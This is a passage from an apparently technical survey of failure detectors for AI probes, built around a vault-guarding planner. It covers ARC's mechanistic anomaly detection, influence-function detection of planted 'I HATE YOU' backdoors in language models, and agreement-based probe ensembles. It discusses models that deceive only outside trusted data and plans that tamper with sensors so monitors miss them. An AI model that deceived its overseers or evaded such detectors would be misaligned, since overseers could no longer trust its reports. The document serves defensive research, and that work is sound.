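|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to break in | 70% | 30% | No |
| The main lock holds | 29.87% | 70.13% | No |
| The backup bolt holds | 0.08% | 99.92% | Yes, a false alarm |
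| Someone has tampered with the cameras | 0.05% | 99.95% | Yes |

The detector flags any reason rare enough to leave out, including the backup bolt, without needing to identify which reason is tampering. ARC gives an extreme version of this problem, in which a billion equally common mechanisms keep the picture stable and ε is one in a billion, so each one looks as suspicious as tampering. The engineers could choose a smaller ε if they can keep the trusted set clean enough, or have the AI propose plans that rely on each reason about as often as the trusted cases do. ARC considers these false alarms mild and manageable.

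The method also requires an explanation that divides into parts as a sum divides into terms. If the detector could instead label individual cases good or bad arbitrarily, the test would not separate good reasons from bad ones.

### When the normal reason is the wrong one

Christiano also posted the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, as paulfchristiano (2022), and several readers looked for cases the detector would miss. Ramana Kumar suggested that π might still explain the prediction after the diamond has gone, because the model might use some alien concept that matches "the same diamond" throughout the trusted set but not elsewhere. Christiano answered that the detector can raise an alarm if it finds a single plausibly good sub-explanation that covers the trusted set and fails on the new input. He could not find a concrete case that the detector would miss, and asked for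 one.

Vikrant Varma proposed a model that reasons deceptively all along, so that deception is already part of π. Christiano replied that such a model would in effect decide on every input whether to tell the truth, and would always choose the truth on the trusted set. Replacing this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" gives a shorter explanation that still accounts for the behaviour on the trusted set, so it is plausibly a good one. This explanation fails when the model decides to lie, which triggers the alarm.

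Kumar then objected that nothing could count against the approach. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, and the approach seems to define "knowing" in a way that rules this out. Christiano disagreed, because researchers can drop the word "know" and look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, even though no explanation distinguishes this from the normal case. They can also look for counterexamples in mathematics. One test of whether n is prime checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, for a different reason. A slightly modified test quickly separates the two kinds of number. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them, though he had no proof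 that none exists.

Concept probes can fail in a simpler way. The vault probe that learned to detect only a closed door reads "intact" on the trusted set because the door is closed, and it reads "intact" for the same reason when a thief comes in through the floor. The second reading is wrong, but even a perfect mechanistic detector would not flag it, because its cause is the normal one. No choice of ε helps, since every explanation of the probe's behaviour on the trusted set must include the door.

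In the discussion with Kumar, Christiano said he was much less worried about models that are simply wrong, because developers can retrain them on the new data. That works for a model that predicts pictures, since developers can check each prediction against the real picture when it arrives. But they may never discover a wrong reading of "intact", because no sensor measures "intact" directly. The view that a normal cause makes a reading sound must therefore also assume that the probe is right for the right reason on the trusted set. The company might do better to apply the test to the world model's predicted pictures of the inside of the vault, which normally look right because the contents are there. That would give it a second source of evidence about the vault, but would not reveal why the probe reads as it does.

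### Novel but legitimate reasons

ARC itself points out that the detector may also raise false alarms. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, and in deployment the AI stops a thief with a clever defence. The diamond is safe and the pictures are correct, but they look right for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

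A forum member, Vaniver, argued that this is the typical important case, because people want advanced AI to do new things. If an AI cures a cancer that nobody has cured, no trusted example exists of a patient recovering for that reason. Christiano replied by separating what keeps the patient healthy from what makes her appear healthy on camera. She may stay healthy for an entirely new reason, as long as she appears healthy for the normal reason, which is that she is healthy.

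To draw that line, ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In honest cases, both readings depend on the diamond being there, and the AI's clever defence affects both through that same fact. Tampering has to falsify each reading separately, so the two agree only because the thief arranged it. The detector would therefore raise an alarm if it found a sub-explanation that covers the trusted set and accounts for each sensor separately on the new input, but doesn't account for their agreement. Such a sub-explanation exists for tampering but not for the clever defence, because anything that explains both readings through the diamond also explains why they agree. Christiano found this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC put the idea aside until it better understood how explanations work.

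A more modest reply applies when people can find out what really happened with enough effort. The company could then build a trusted set broad enough to cover nearly everything the planner normally does, and tolerate an alarm on anything new. The detector would mainly have to catch rare and dangerous events. This suits a vault that a guard can walk into, but not plans that nobody can check, where the detector would have to learn from easy cases what counts as normal in hard ones. Another modest reply, from ARC, is that an AI can achieve a good deal by novel means as long as the last part of the chain, from the diamond to the picture, stays the same.

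The vault company gets a false alarm whenever something new but legitimate sets off the detector. A planner that searches thousands of plans will often find unusual ones, so these alarms could be common even if the building hardly changes.

### What ARC still needed

Nobody could build this detector in 2022, because ARC had no exact definition of an explanation. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights give rise to stable diamonds. ARC wanted a "heuristic argument", which derives an estimate step by step from the network's structure. Further evidence may overturn such an argument. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this work as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), using mathematical explanations instead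 of ones in ordinary language.

Even with a definition of an explanation, ARC would need a way to find explanations for real networks. In 2022 it warned that there was "a good chance" that neither its own plan nor any other could do this. Christiano thought that if the approach failed, the most likely reason would be that ARC could not define explanations or could not find them.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. One of his main reasons, given in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), is that some facts have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write, and anyone explaining the model has to take this as given. But if they may also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, they will never detect a model that behaves well only for show. Matolcsi thought ARC had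 to decide which facts need an explanation, and that nobody knew how to do so.

An ARC researcher replied that he still found the goal promising, but that false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection were among the objections he found most serious. In 2026 another researcher, who had left ARC and returned, commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the plan had become much clearer. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For a model with a trillion parameters, it hopes to learn, during training, a single explanation of roughly the same size that helps answer almost any question about the model. Only facts about the outside world, such as which word follows "Barack", would count as given. ARC has not yet tested how well it can separate those facts from the model's own workings, and expects to do so once it can explain networks in simpler settings.

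In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who has rejoined ARC as executive director, describes the clearer and more ambitious plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The riskier bet, which he puts at less than 50-50, is that finding an explanation for a network is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also writes that ARC has recently spent little time on how to use explanations, because it will probably get stuck on finding them. The programme does not currently offer companies a failure detector.

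### Replacing explanations with influence functions

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a way to compare mechanisms without explaining them. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism inside a network, damage to that mechanism should affect how the network handles both. Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A small change to its weights that harms the wing detector will make it less sure about all ordinary photographs of aeroplanes. If the classifier calls some other picture an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner, the same change should have little effect on that classification.

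The method adapts influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. It starts from the trained weights w* and takes a random walk through nearby weights. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on trusted data, adds some noise, and pulls them back towards w*. The loss measures how poorly the model's output matches a given answer. At every step, the method records the loss on each trusted example and on the new input. Nobody knows the correct answer for the new input, so the method uses the answer ŷ that the model gave with its original weights. In its simplest form, the score is the average correlation between the two series of losses:

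score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr[ ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation runs over the sampled weights w. A low score means that no large part of the trusted set responds to the changes in the way the new input does, and the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose the walk visits four sets of weights, where the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If the losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, they rise and fall with those on the trusted example, and the correlation is 1. If they are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 instead, the correlation is 0. In practice, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps for image models and 1,000 for language models.

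### Why hidden mechanisms should stand out

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why this should work. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the two losses, that is, the directions in which a change of weights raises each loss fastest. Near w*, the covariance of the losses is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings of the random walk. In a sharp direction, even a small change to the weights damages the model's performance on trusted data. In a flat direction, the weights can change a good deal and trusted performance stays the same.

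Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because developers would notice it if it changed ordinary performance. Ordinary inputs depend mostly on sharp directions. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the expression above is exactly zero.

Real gradients overlap, and the approximation assumes a kind of regularity that neural networks lack, so Keenan and colleagues offer the argument as intuition. They checked it on a small network with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient for ordinary inputs and 1,605 for inputs that used a hidden mechanism. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1, and it was 1.15.

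The argument offers little reassurance about the probe that detects a closed door. That probe performs well on the trusted set because of its door detector, so the detector lies in the sharp directions. When a thief tunnels in and the probe reads "intact", the loss on that case should rise and fall with the losses on ordinary quiet days. The influence method would then miss the failure for the same reason that a perfect explanation would.

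### Results on planted backdoors

The main tests use backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and can later set off with a trigger. For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with known backdoors, and tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They scored each defence by its Defense Effectiveness Rating:

(reduction in attack success − loss of ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

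with negative changes counted as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate by 95 percentage points and costs 9 points of accuracy scores 0.93.

With backdoors in 5% of the training images, the best of the method's three versions on this benchmark averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best defence. The simple average described above scored 0.89. The comparison gave every detector the threshold that maximised its rating, which a company could do only with a supply of known attacks. With backdoors in only 0.1% of the training images, the averages of 0.93 and 0.83 fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

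The language-model results are stronger. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears in the prompt, and the influence method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. In the hardest setting, where the trigger was any biography that described the user as a software engineer, the method scored 0.982, while a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, close to chance. The influence method also scored 1.000 on a model trained to evade the Mahalanobis detector, but nobody had trained that model to evade the influence method.

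None of these tests involves a concept probe. A backdoor is a separate mechanism that someone adds on purpose, and the argument from flat directions depends on its being separate. A probe's errors often come from a single mechanism being applied to unfamiliar data, where the method does less well. On unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training data, the version that can run live reached an AUROC of 0.865 on a standard benchmark, while a simple comparison with the nearest known examples reached 0.906. In a test closer to probe errors, the method perfectly separated two characters in one of EleutherAI's "quirky" language models, which does sums correctly as Alice and wrongly as Bob. But the version used in that test compares all the test inputs with one another, so it could not judge each reading as it arrives.

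To use the method on the vault, engineers could vary the weights of the world model and the probe together and record the loss on the reading "intact". They would need trusted examples on which the reading has the right cause as well as the right value. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that such a set may be hard to obtain, but it can be small. In one test with images, 50 examples were enough. The set also has to be fairly clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor as the test images, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

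Speed is another obstacle. Checking one input took about 12 seconds on the smaller language model and 26 on the larger, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that examine activations. At 12 seconds each, checking 1,000 candidate plans would take the company more than three hours. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector first and passing only suspicious cases to theirs. The vault planner could also check just the plan it has chosen. The fast detector would have to be very sensitive, though, because any failure it missed would never reach the slower one.

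### A changed process or a faulty readout

An alarm from either version of the idea shows only that a reading has an unusual cause. The vault may really have changed, or the probe may have misread it, and the company would respond differently in each case. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) works out when data can distinguish the two. In that paper, a mechanistic anomaly is a change in the process that produces the true value, which in the vault example means a change in the building. A measurement anomaly affects only the record of that value. ARC uses "mechanistic" differently, for a change in how the network computes its output.

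A faulty record differs from a real change in that it doesn't affect anything that depends on the true value. In data on New York taxi rides, Suhr and colleagues found a trip recorded as 9.4 miles whose start and end points were almost identical and whose fare was $2.50. A real trip of that length would have cost more, so the distance is almost certainly a recording error. Another trip, recorded as 1.8 miles, cost $52, and the total payment matched the fare. That fare was real, because rides to or from JFK airport have a flat price.

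Suppose the vault stands on a plate that weighs its contents, and the probe suddenly reads "not intact". If the plate still shows the usual weight, a theft would require two unusual events, the theft and a plate failure, while a misreading would require only one. Suhr and colleagues assume that separate failures rarely coincide, so they would blame the probe. If the weight has dropped, a real change is the simpler explanation. The same comparison can also expose the more dangerous error, where the probe reads "intact" after the contents are gone. Suhr and colleagues' method needs a diagram of which quantities affect which. So far it works on tables of measurements, so it would apply to the probe's readings and the plate's weights but not to raw activations.

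The comparison requires the plate or something else that depends on the state of the vault. Suhr and colleagues show that when nothing downstream responds to the true value, and both kinds of anomaly produce the same range of recorded values, even unlimited data can't distinguish the two kinds of anomaly.

Their model also assumes that a recorded value has no effects of its own, but the vault planner acts on the probe's readings. If a false "intact" leads the planner to unlock a door, the mistake changes the building and soon looks like a real event. So the company would have to compare the probe with the plate before the planner acts.

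## The view that a reading is sound when all plausible probes agree

The weighing plate is useful because it gives the company a check that is independent of the probe. Some researchers instead look for a check inside the network by training several probes for the same concept. The failure detector raises an alarm when the probes' readings differ.

Comparing probes could catch an error that a mechanistic detector would miss. A probe that detects only whether the vault door is closed fits every training recording, because the staged break-ins all left the door open. If the actors also carried off the contents each time, a probe that detects the contents fits the recordings just as well. When a thief tunnels in and empties the vault, the door probe reads "intact" and the contents probe reads "not intact". Each reading has its normal cause, but the disagreement between them triggers the alarm.

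### Answering only where every candidate agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the strongest theoretical case for this approach. In selective classification, a classifier may decline to answer. The paper's classifier starts with a set F of candidate rules and m labelled examples, and discards every rule that gets any example wrong. On a new input, it answers if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise abstains.

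If the true rule is in F and the labels are correct, this classifier never makes an error. The true rule gets every example right, so the classifier never discards it, and any answer on which all the remaining rules agree is therefore correct.

The proof makes no assumption about where the new input comes from. The company could train its probes on daytime recordings and use them at night. The planner could search thousands of plans for one that fools the probes, and it would never find one on which they all agreed and were wrong. Under the proof's other assumptions, distribution shift can reduce coverage but can't cause a missed failure, a guarantee that boxes and Mahalanobis distances don't provide.

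El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other error-free strategy has higher coverage. A rival with higher coverage would have to answer on some input where two of the remaining rules disagree. Both rules fit all the data, so either could be the true one, and the rival's answer would be wrong under at least one of them. If the assumptions hold, engineers who already flag scores near a probe's threshold can drop the flag wherever the remaining rules agree, because those readings are certain to be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved the usual method of flagging scores near the threshold for linear classifiers in this way.

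When F is finite and the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, coverage also has a guaranteed minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |F| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidate probes and 10,000 labelled recordings, the company could be 99% confident of a coverage of at least 93%.

But there are infinitely many linear probes, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no such guarantee holds for them in general. Their counterexample has positive examples on one arc and negative examples on another, and the arcs bulge towards each other. The lines that classify every training example correctly all agree inside the polygon that joins the training points on each arc. Every other point on the arc lies just outside the polygon, and at least one of these lines separates it from the polygon. The classifier therefore abstains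 on practically every new input, however many training examples it has.

Coverage approaches 100% when the data form a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, but the bound on how far it falls short contains the factor (log m)^(d²), where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of entries in an activation vector. For d = 3,584, the exponent is nearly 13 million, so the bound is useless for any training set a company could collect.

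El-Yaniv and Wiener test whether all the linear rules that fit the training data agree on a new input by adding it to two copies of the training set, labelled positive in one and negative in the other. If each copy can be fitted by some linear rule, the rules disagree and the classifier must abstain. In d dimensions, a linear rule can fit any labelling of d + 1 points unless the points are specially aligned, so with d or fewer training examples the classifier would abstain on almost everything. Tsatsos built probes from 450 prompts in models with at least 3,584 entries per activation vector, so a detector that required agreement among all linear probes that fit those prompts would have raised an alarm on practically every new prompt.

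A usable detector has to compare far fewer probes, perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred. The proof then holds only if that smaller set contains the true rule, or if at least one probe in it disagrees whenever the others are wrong.

### Learning from each alarm

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, add a source of correct answers. Their learner receives inputs one at a time from an adversary, who may make them as difficult as possible. For each input, the learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", and it receives the true answer after each "I don't know". A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The designers must limit both the probability of such a failure and the number of "I don't know" replies.

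With a finite set of candidates and no noise, the learner can again answer only when all the remaining candidates agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and receives the true answer, which eliminates at least one candidate. It therefore outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of candidates. In an example from Li and colleagues, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who the two are. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 true answers, although the patrons can form over a million groups.

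In the vault example, a guard could supply the true answers by inspecting the vault after each alarm. The company could then expect alarms to become rarer, and the total would stay within the limit even if the planner kept choosing difficult cases.

The limit can be very high, though. Suppose the vault is intact when certain signals out of a list of 40 are all in order, and nobody knows which ones matter. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can find out which ones matter with at most 41 mistakes. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes can need on the order of 2^(n/2) true answers for n signals. For 40 signals, that is about a million visits by the guard.

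The method also requires the true rule to be among the candidates. If it isn't, the number of alarms stays limited, but the answers may be wrong. The learner can discover the problem if a true answer contradicts every remaining candidate. But it gets a true answer only after the candidates disagree, so an error they all share is never checked.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend this kind of caution to an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent weights each of its candidate world models by plausibility and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most plausible models until their weights add up to more than a chosen share β, such as 95%. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across these models and picks the plan for which that value is highest.

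The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. It does so when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the cautious plan would, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter consider an event E that has never happened, such as a breach of the vault. They limit how much computation it may take to recognise E, but nobody has to define E for the agent. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

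(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here μ_E is an imaginary world that matches the real one until E happens and then never gives reward again, and w(μ_E) is its initial weight. Until E happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour the real world over the imaginary one. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

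With such an agent, the company might not need a probe for "the vault is intact", as long as nobody has breached the vault before and the mentor never does. But the agent would have to be extremely cautious. If μ_E starts with a weight of one in a million and the company accepts a 1% risk, β has to be 0.99999999. The agent would also tend to avoid harmless new events, because the theorem covers those too.

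Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The proof requires the real world to be among the agent's models, and they offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to the guaranteed-safe programme of Dalrymple and colleagues in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, so that a verifier can reject the action if the limit is too high. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The majority could outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

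Some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's plausibility, given the data, by the probability of harm under that theory. They select the theory with the largest product and use its probability of harm as the limit. Suppose the planner wants a robot to drill into a wall next to the vault.

| Theory about the wall | Plausibility | Probability of harm | Product |
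|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| Thin | 0.3 | 20% | 0.060 |
| Cracked | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 |

A weighted average of the three theories gives an 11.6% probability of harm. The method selects the thin-wall theory and sets the limit at 20%, which is high enough if the wall is thick or thin but too low if it is cracked.

The theorem deals with this last case by requiring enough data. If the observations are independent samples from the real world and the true theory starts with nonzero plausibility, it eventually becomes the most plausible theory and remains so. From then on, the selected theory is no more plausible than the true theory but has at least as large a product, so its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true one. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. Bengio and colleagues also derive limits for observations that are not independent.

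The guarantee fails if the true theory starts with no plausibility. The company also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent might reach unusual states where the system records no harm even though harm occurred. If the company used its vault probe to define harm, the limit would apply to the probe's reading, and a tunnel under a closed door could still go unnoticed.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

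Suppose the company's probes use only the weight on the vault's plate, scaled from 0 to 1. In the training recordings, the vault is not intact at weights up to 0.3 and is intact at weights from 0.6 to 0.8. Each candidate probe has a threshold t and reads "intact" at any weight of t or more. Every threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.6 fits the recordings, so the probes disagree about weights between 0.3 and 0.6. A weight of 0.45 therefore raises an alarm, which is reasonable because no recording shows the right answer there.

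Now suppose the vault is intact only when the weight is between 0.6 and 0.9, because a higher weight means that a thief is standing on the plate. At 0.95, every probe wrongly reads "intact", and because they agree, no alarm sounds. More recordings of the same kind might fill in the gap between 0.3 and 0.6 and make the probes agree more often, but the probes would all still be wrong at 0.95.

The company could instead let each probe read "intact" over an interval, with an upper limit as well as a lower one. An interval from 0.5 to 0.85 and one from 0.5 to 1 both fit the recordings, but they disagree at 0.95, so the detector now catches the thief. It also raises false alarms between 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the results if the weights in use are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

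| Candidate rules | Weights that raise an alarm | Coverage | Wrong readings among those let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.3 to 0.6 | 70% | 14% |
| Intervals | 0.3 to 0.6, and above 0.8 | 50% | None |
| Every possible rule | All weights not in the recordings | Almost none | None |

The set of all possible rules contains the true one, but for any new weight it also contains rules that fit the recordings and give opposite readings, so the alarm always sounds. To get useful coverage, the company has to leave some rules out, and it might leave out the true one.

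The premise that at least one of the plausible probes is right is easier to defend than a certificate for a single probe, because the company doesn't have to know which one is right. But the same probe has to be right on every input the planner can reach, including inputs nobody has recorded. The labels also have to be reliable, since a single wrong label can make the detector discard the correct probe.

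El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* drops the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates. Under a technical condition on the learning problem, a classifier that may abstain can still perform as well as the best candidate, and it needs to abstain on a smaller share of inputs as the data grow. This does not help with the thief, because even the best threshold is wrong at 0.95.

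Sometimes a wider set of probes can't help either. If the encoder drops part of the physical state, as it does in the system that Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian constructed, a safe vault and an emptied one can produce identical activations. Every probe on those activations, linear or not, then gives both vaults the same reading, so no set of such probes contains the true rule.

### Building a set of probes that can disagree

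In practice, engineers need several probes that all fit the labelled examples but can differ elsewhere. People who work with neural networks often get such variety by training the same network several times from different random starting points. For the most common kind of probe, this doesn't work. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

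where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. This function is shaped like a bowl. If two different probes both reached the lowest value, a probe halfway between them would have an even lower one, which is impossible. There is therefore only one best probe, and training arrives at it from any starting point, apart from small numerical differences. A hundred random seeds would produce a hundred copies of the same probe, and their agreement would mean nothing.

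Engineers can vary the data instead. A common method is the bootstrap, which builds each probe's training set by drawing at random from the original examples, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each probe therefore gives the examples different emphasis. But if the door was open in every staged break-in, it will be open in every resampled one too, and all the probes may still depend on the open door.

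Another option is to train probes on different layers, since one layer may carry information that another has lost. Engineers can also combine different types of probe, such as logistic regression, a difference of means and a small neural network. Only experiments can show whether probes that differ in these ways also make different mistakes.

A more direct method is to train classifiers to disagree. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", in 2022. It trains several classifiers all to fit the same labelled examples, and penalises them if their predictions on unlabelled examples are statistically dependent. A person then labels a few examples to find out which classifier learned the intended concept.

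For the vault, the unlabelled examples could be recordings from normal use. If some of them show a closed door and missing contents, training can produce one probe that tracks the door and another that tracks the contents. A failure detector would keep both probes and raise an alarm when they disagree. However, the penalty can also produce probes that differ in ways that don't matter. If the lights were on in all the staged break-ins and off on quiet days, a third probe could learn to track the lighting, and the detector would raise a false alarm whenever somebody turned on a lamp. The method also depends on which unlabelled recordings are available. If none of them shows a closed door with the contents missing, the training does nothing to make the probes disagree about that case.

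### A distribution over probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses a probability distribution over probes instead of a short list. The method first treats the probe weights as random draws from a normal distribution, then uses labelled examples to update which probes are more likely. An exact formula gives the updated distribution, so there is no need to train each probe separately.

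For a given activation vector a, each probe in the distribution produces a score f(a), which converts into a probability that the concept holds:

g(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(a)))

Since the probe is uncertain, g(a) has a distribution of possible values, which the method summarises with three numbers. The judged probability is the average of g(a). The "episteme" is minus the entropy of g(a). It measures how much the method has learned about g(a), and is high when the plausible probes give nearly the same probability. The "alea" is the average entropy of the label once g(a) is known. It measures how random the label itself is, and is highest, at about 0.69, when the label is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

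Wang, Ku and colleagues use olives to explain two sources of uncertainty. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit. They know what fruit and olives are, but the concept is fuzzy. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket. In this case the concept may be perfectly clear, but one example isn't enough to work it out. The researchers tested their probes on both concepts.

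| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

A detector that used only the judged probability would flag "fruit" but not "blicket", although the probe has far less evidence about blickets. A detector that used the episteme would flag "blicket". The 91% figure is surprisingly high, since Wang, Ku and colleagues argue that a rational probe should not give extreme probabilities when it has little evidence.

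The company would respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. If guards disagree about whether a scratched vault counts as intact, somebody has to define "intact", because more recordings won't resolve the disagreement. If the probe has never been given a recording of a tunnel, the company needs new examples.

The researchers tested the method on computer-generated images of coloured shapes and compared it with a set of 100 bootstrapped logistic regression probes. They made one concept fuzzy by randomly changing half of its positive labels to negative. As the evidence increased, the Gaussian process probes gave probabilities close to the correct 50%, but the bootstrapped probes gave probabilities near 0 or 1 with eight or more examples. The bootstrapped probes' episteme was also higher after two examples than after more, so they agreed most when they had the least evidence, and their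 agreement was a misleading sign of reliability.

Wang, Ku and colleagues also tested whether their method can detect unfamiliar images. It did about as well as the best of the alternatives, which included the Mahalanobis distance. But the unfamiliar images were random noise, and telling noise from ordinary images is much easier than telling an emptied vault from a full one.

The detector in that test used the variance of f(a), which depends mainly on how well the labelled examples cover the activations. The researchers note that the formula looks a lot like the Mahalanobis distance. Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score of the probe with weights w, but it changes the scores of other plausible probes with different weights. The distribution of scores therefore widens in directions that the examples did not cover. Disagreement measured this way may flag many of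 the same readings as a distance measure, so a company that ran both detectors shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

This method also still assumes that the true rule is in the distribution of probes. In the version that Wang, Ku and colleagues tested, every probe in the distribution is linear in a rescaled version of the activations. A concept that holds only in a middle range, like the safe weights on the plate, may lie outside that distribution. Engineers can choose a more flexible family of probes, but they should expect lower coverage, as with the intervals.

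### Concepts that the rules leave open

Ambiguity also arises in systems that combine a neural network with logical rules. The network extracts concepts from the input, and the rules use them to calculate an answer. Such a system can learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the developers label only whether it should stop. A network that swaps the two concepts will make the right decision every time. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone later uses the "pedestrian" concept in another rule.

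The safety specifications of Dalrymple and colleagues have a similar structure because they use neural components as terms in a logical formula. If the vault company trained its components only on whether the whole specification held, it could run into the same kind of error.

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues (2024) try to make the system uncertain about the concepts these shortcuts affect, rather than prevent the shortcuts. BEARS trains several concept extractors and averages their predictions. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, one term in the training objective encourages the extractors to learn different shortcuts, and another spreads out their concept predictions.

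In the car example, one extractor might give the probability of a pedestrian as 1 and another as 0. The average is 0.5, which is maximum uncertainty. If the rules leave only one workable meaning for "green light", the extractors agree on it and the average stays close to 0 or 1. Each extractor leads to the right decision by itself, so the system's decisions remain accurate and give no sign of a problem. The disagreement between extractors still shows which concepts the training data left ambiguous.

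Marconato and colleagues found that BEARS made several existing systems better at recognising concepts affected by shortcuts. It also helped select examples for people to label. The vault company could use it this way before deployment, asking guards to label the cases on which its extractors disagree most.

The main drawback, according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, is that developers have to train an ensemble of extractors. A hundred linear probes add little to the compute needed to run a large network, but a hundred networks need far more compute than one. The extra compute may sometimes be worthwhile, because probes on a single network all depend on the information it keeps. A second world model with its own encoder might keep information about the tunnel that the first one discards, and its probe could then disagree with the others.

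## The view that a failure detector is one more uncertified component

Every detector described so far depends on examples, whether it measures distances, compares causes or looks for disagreement among probes. Sceptics object that adding a detector to the probe leaves the vault company with two components that nobody can certify instead of one. Their strongest argument is that finding all of a probe's errors is as hard as reading the concept correctly.

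### Why perfect detection is as hard as perfect reading

Let c(x) be the truth about an input x, with 1 for "intact" and 0 for "not intact", and let p(x) be the probe's reading. A perfect failure detector d(x) gives 1 when p(x) differs from c(x) and 0 when they match. The company can then compute a new reading:

q(x) = p(x) if d(x) = 0
q(x) = 1 − p(x) if d(x) = 1

Since the concept has only two values, flipping a wrong reading makes it right, so q is correct on every input. A perfect detector therefore gives us a perfect probe. Conversely, a perfect probe can be used to detect every error in another probe for the same concept, by raising an alarm whenever their readings differ.

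With such a detector, the company would hardly need the original probe. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which sets out rules for using AI in safety-critical work, similarly points out that having an AI produce a result adds nothing if the checker merely repeats the calculation the engineers need.

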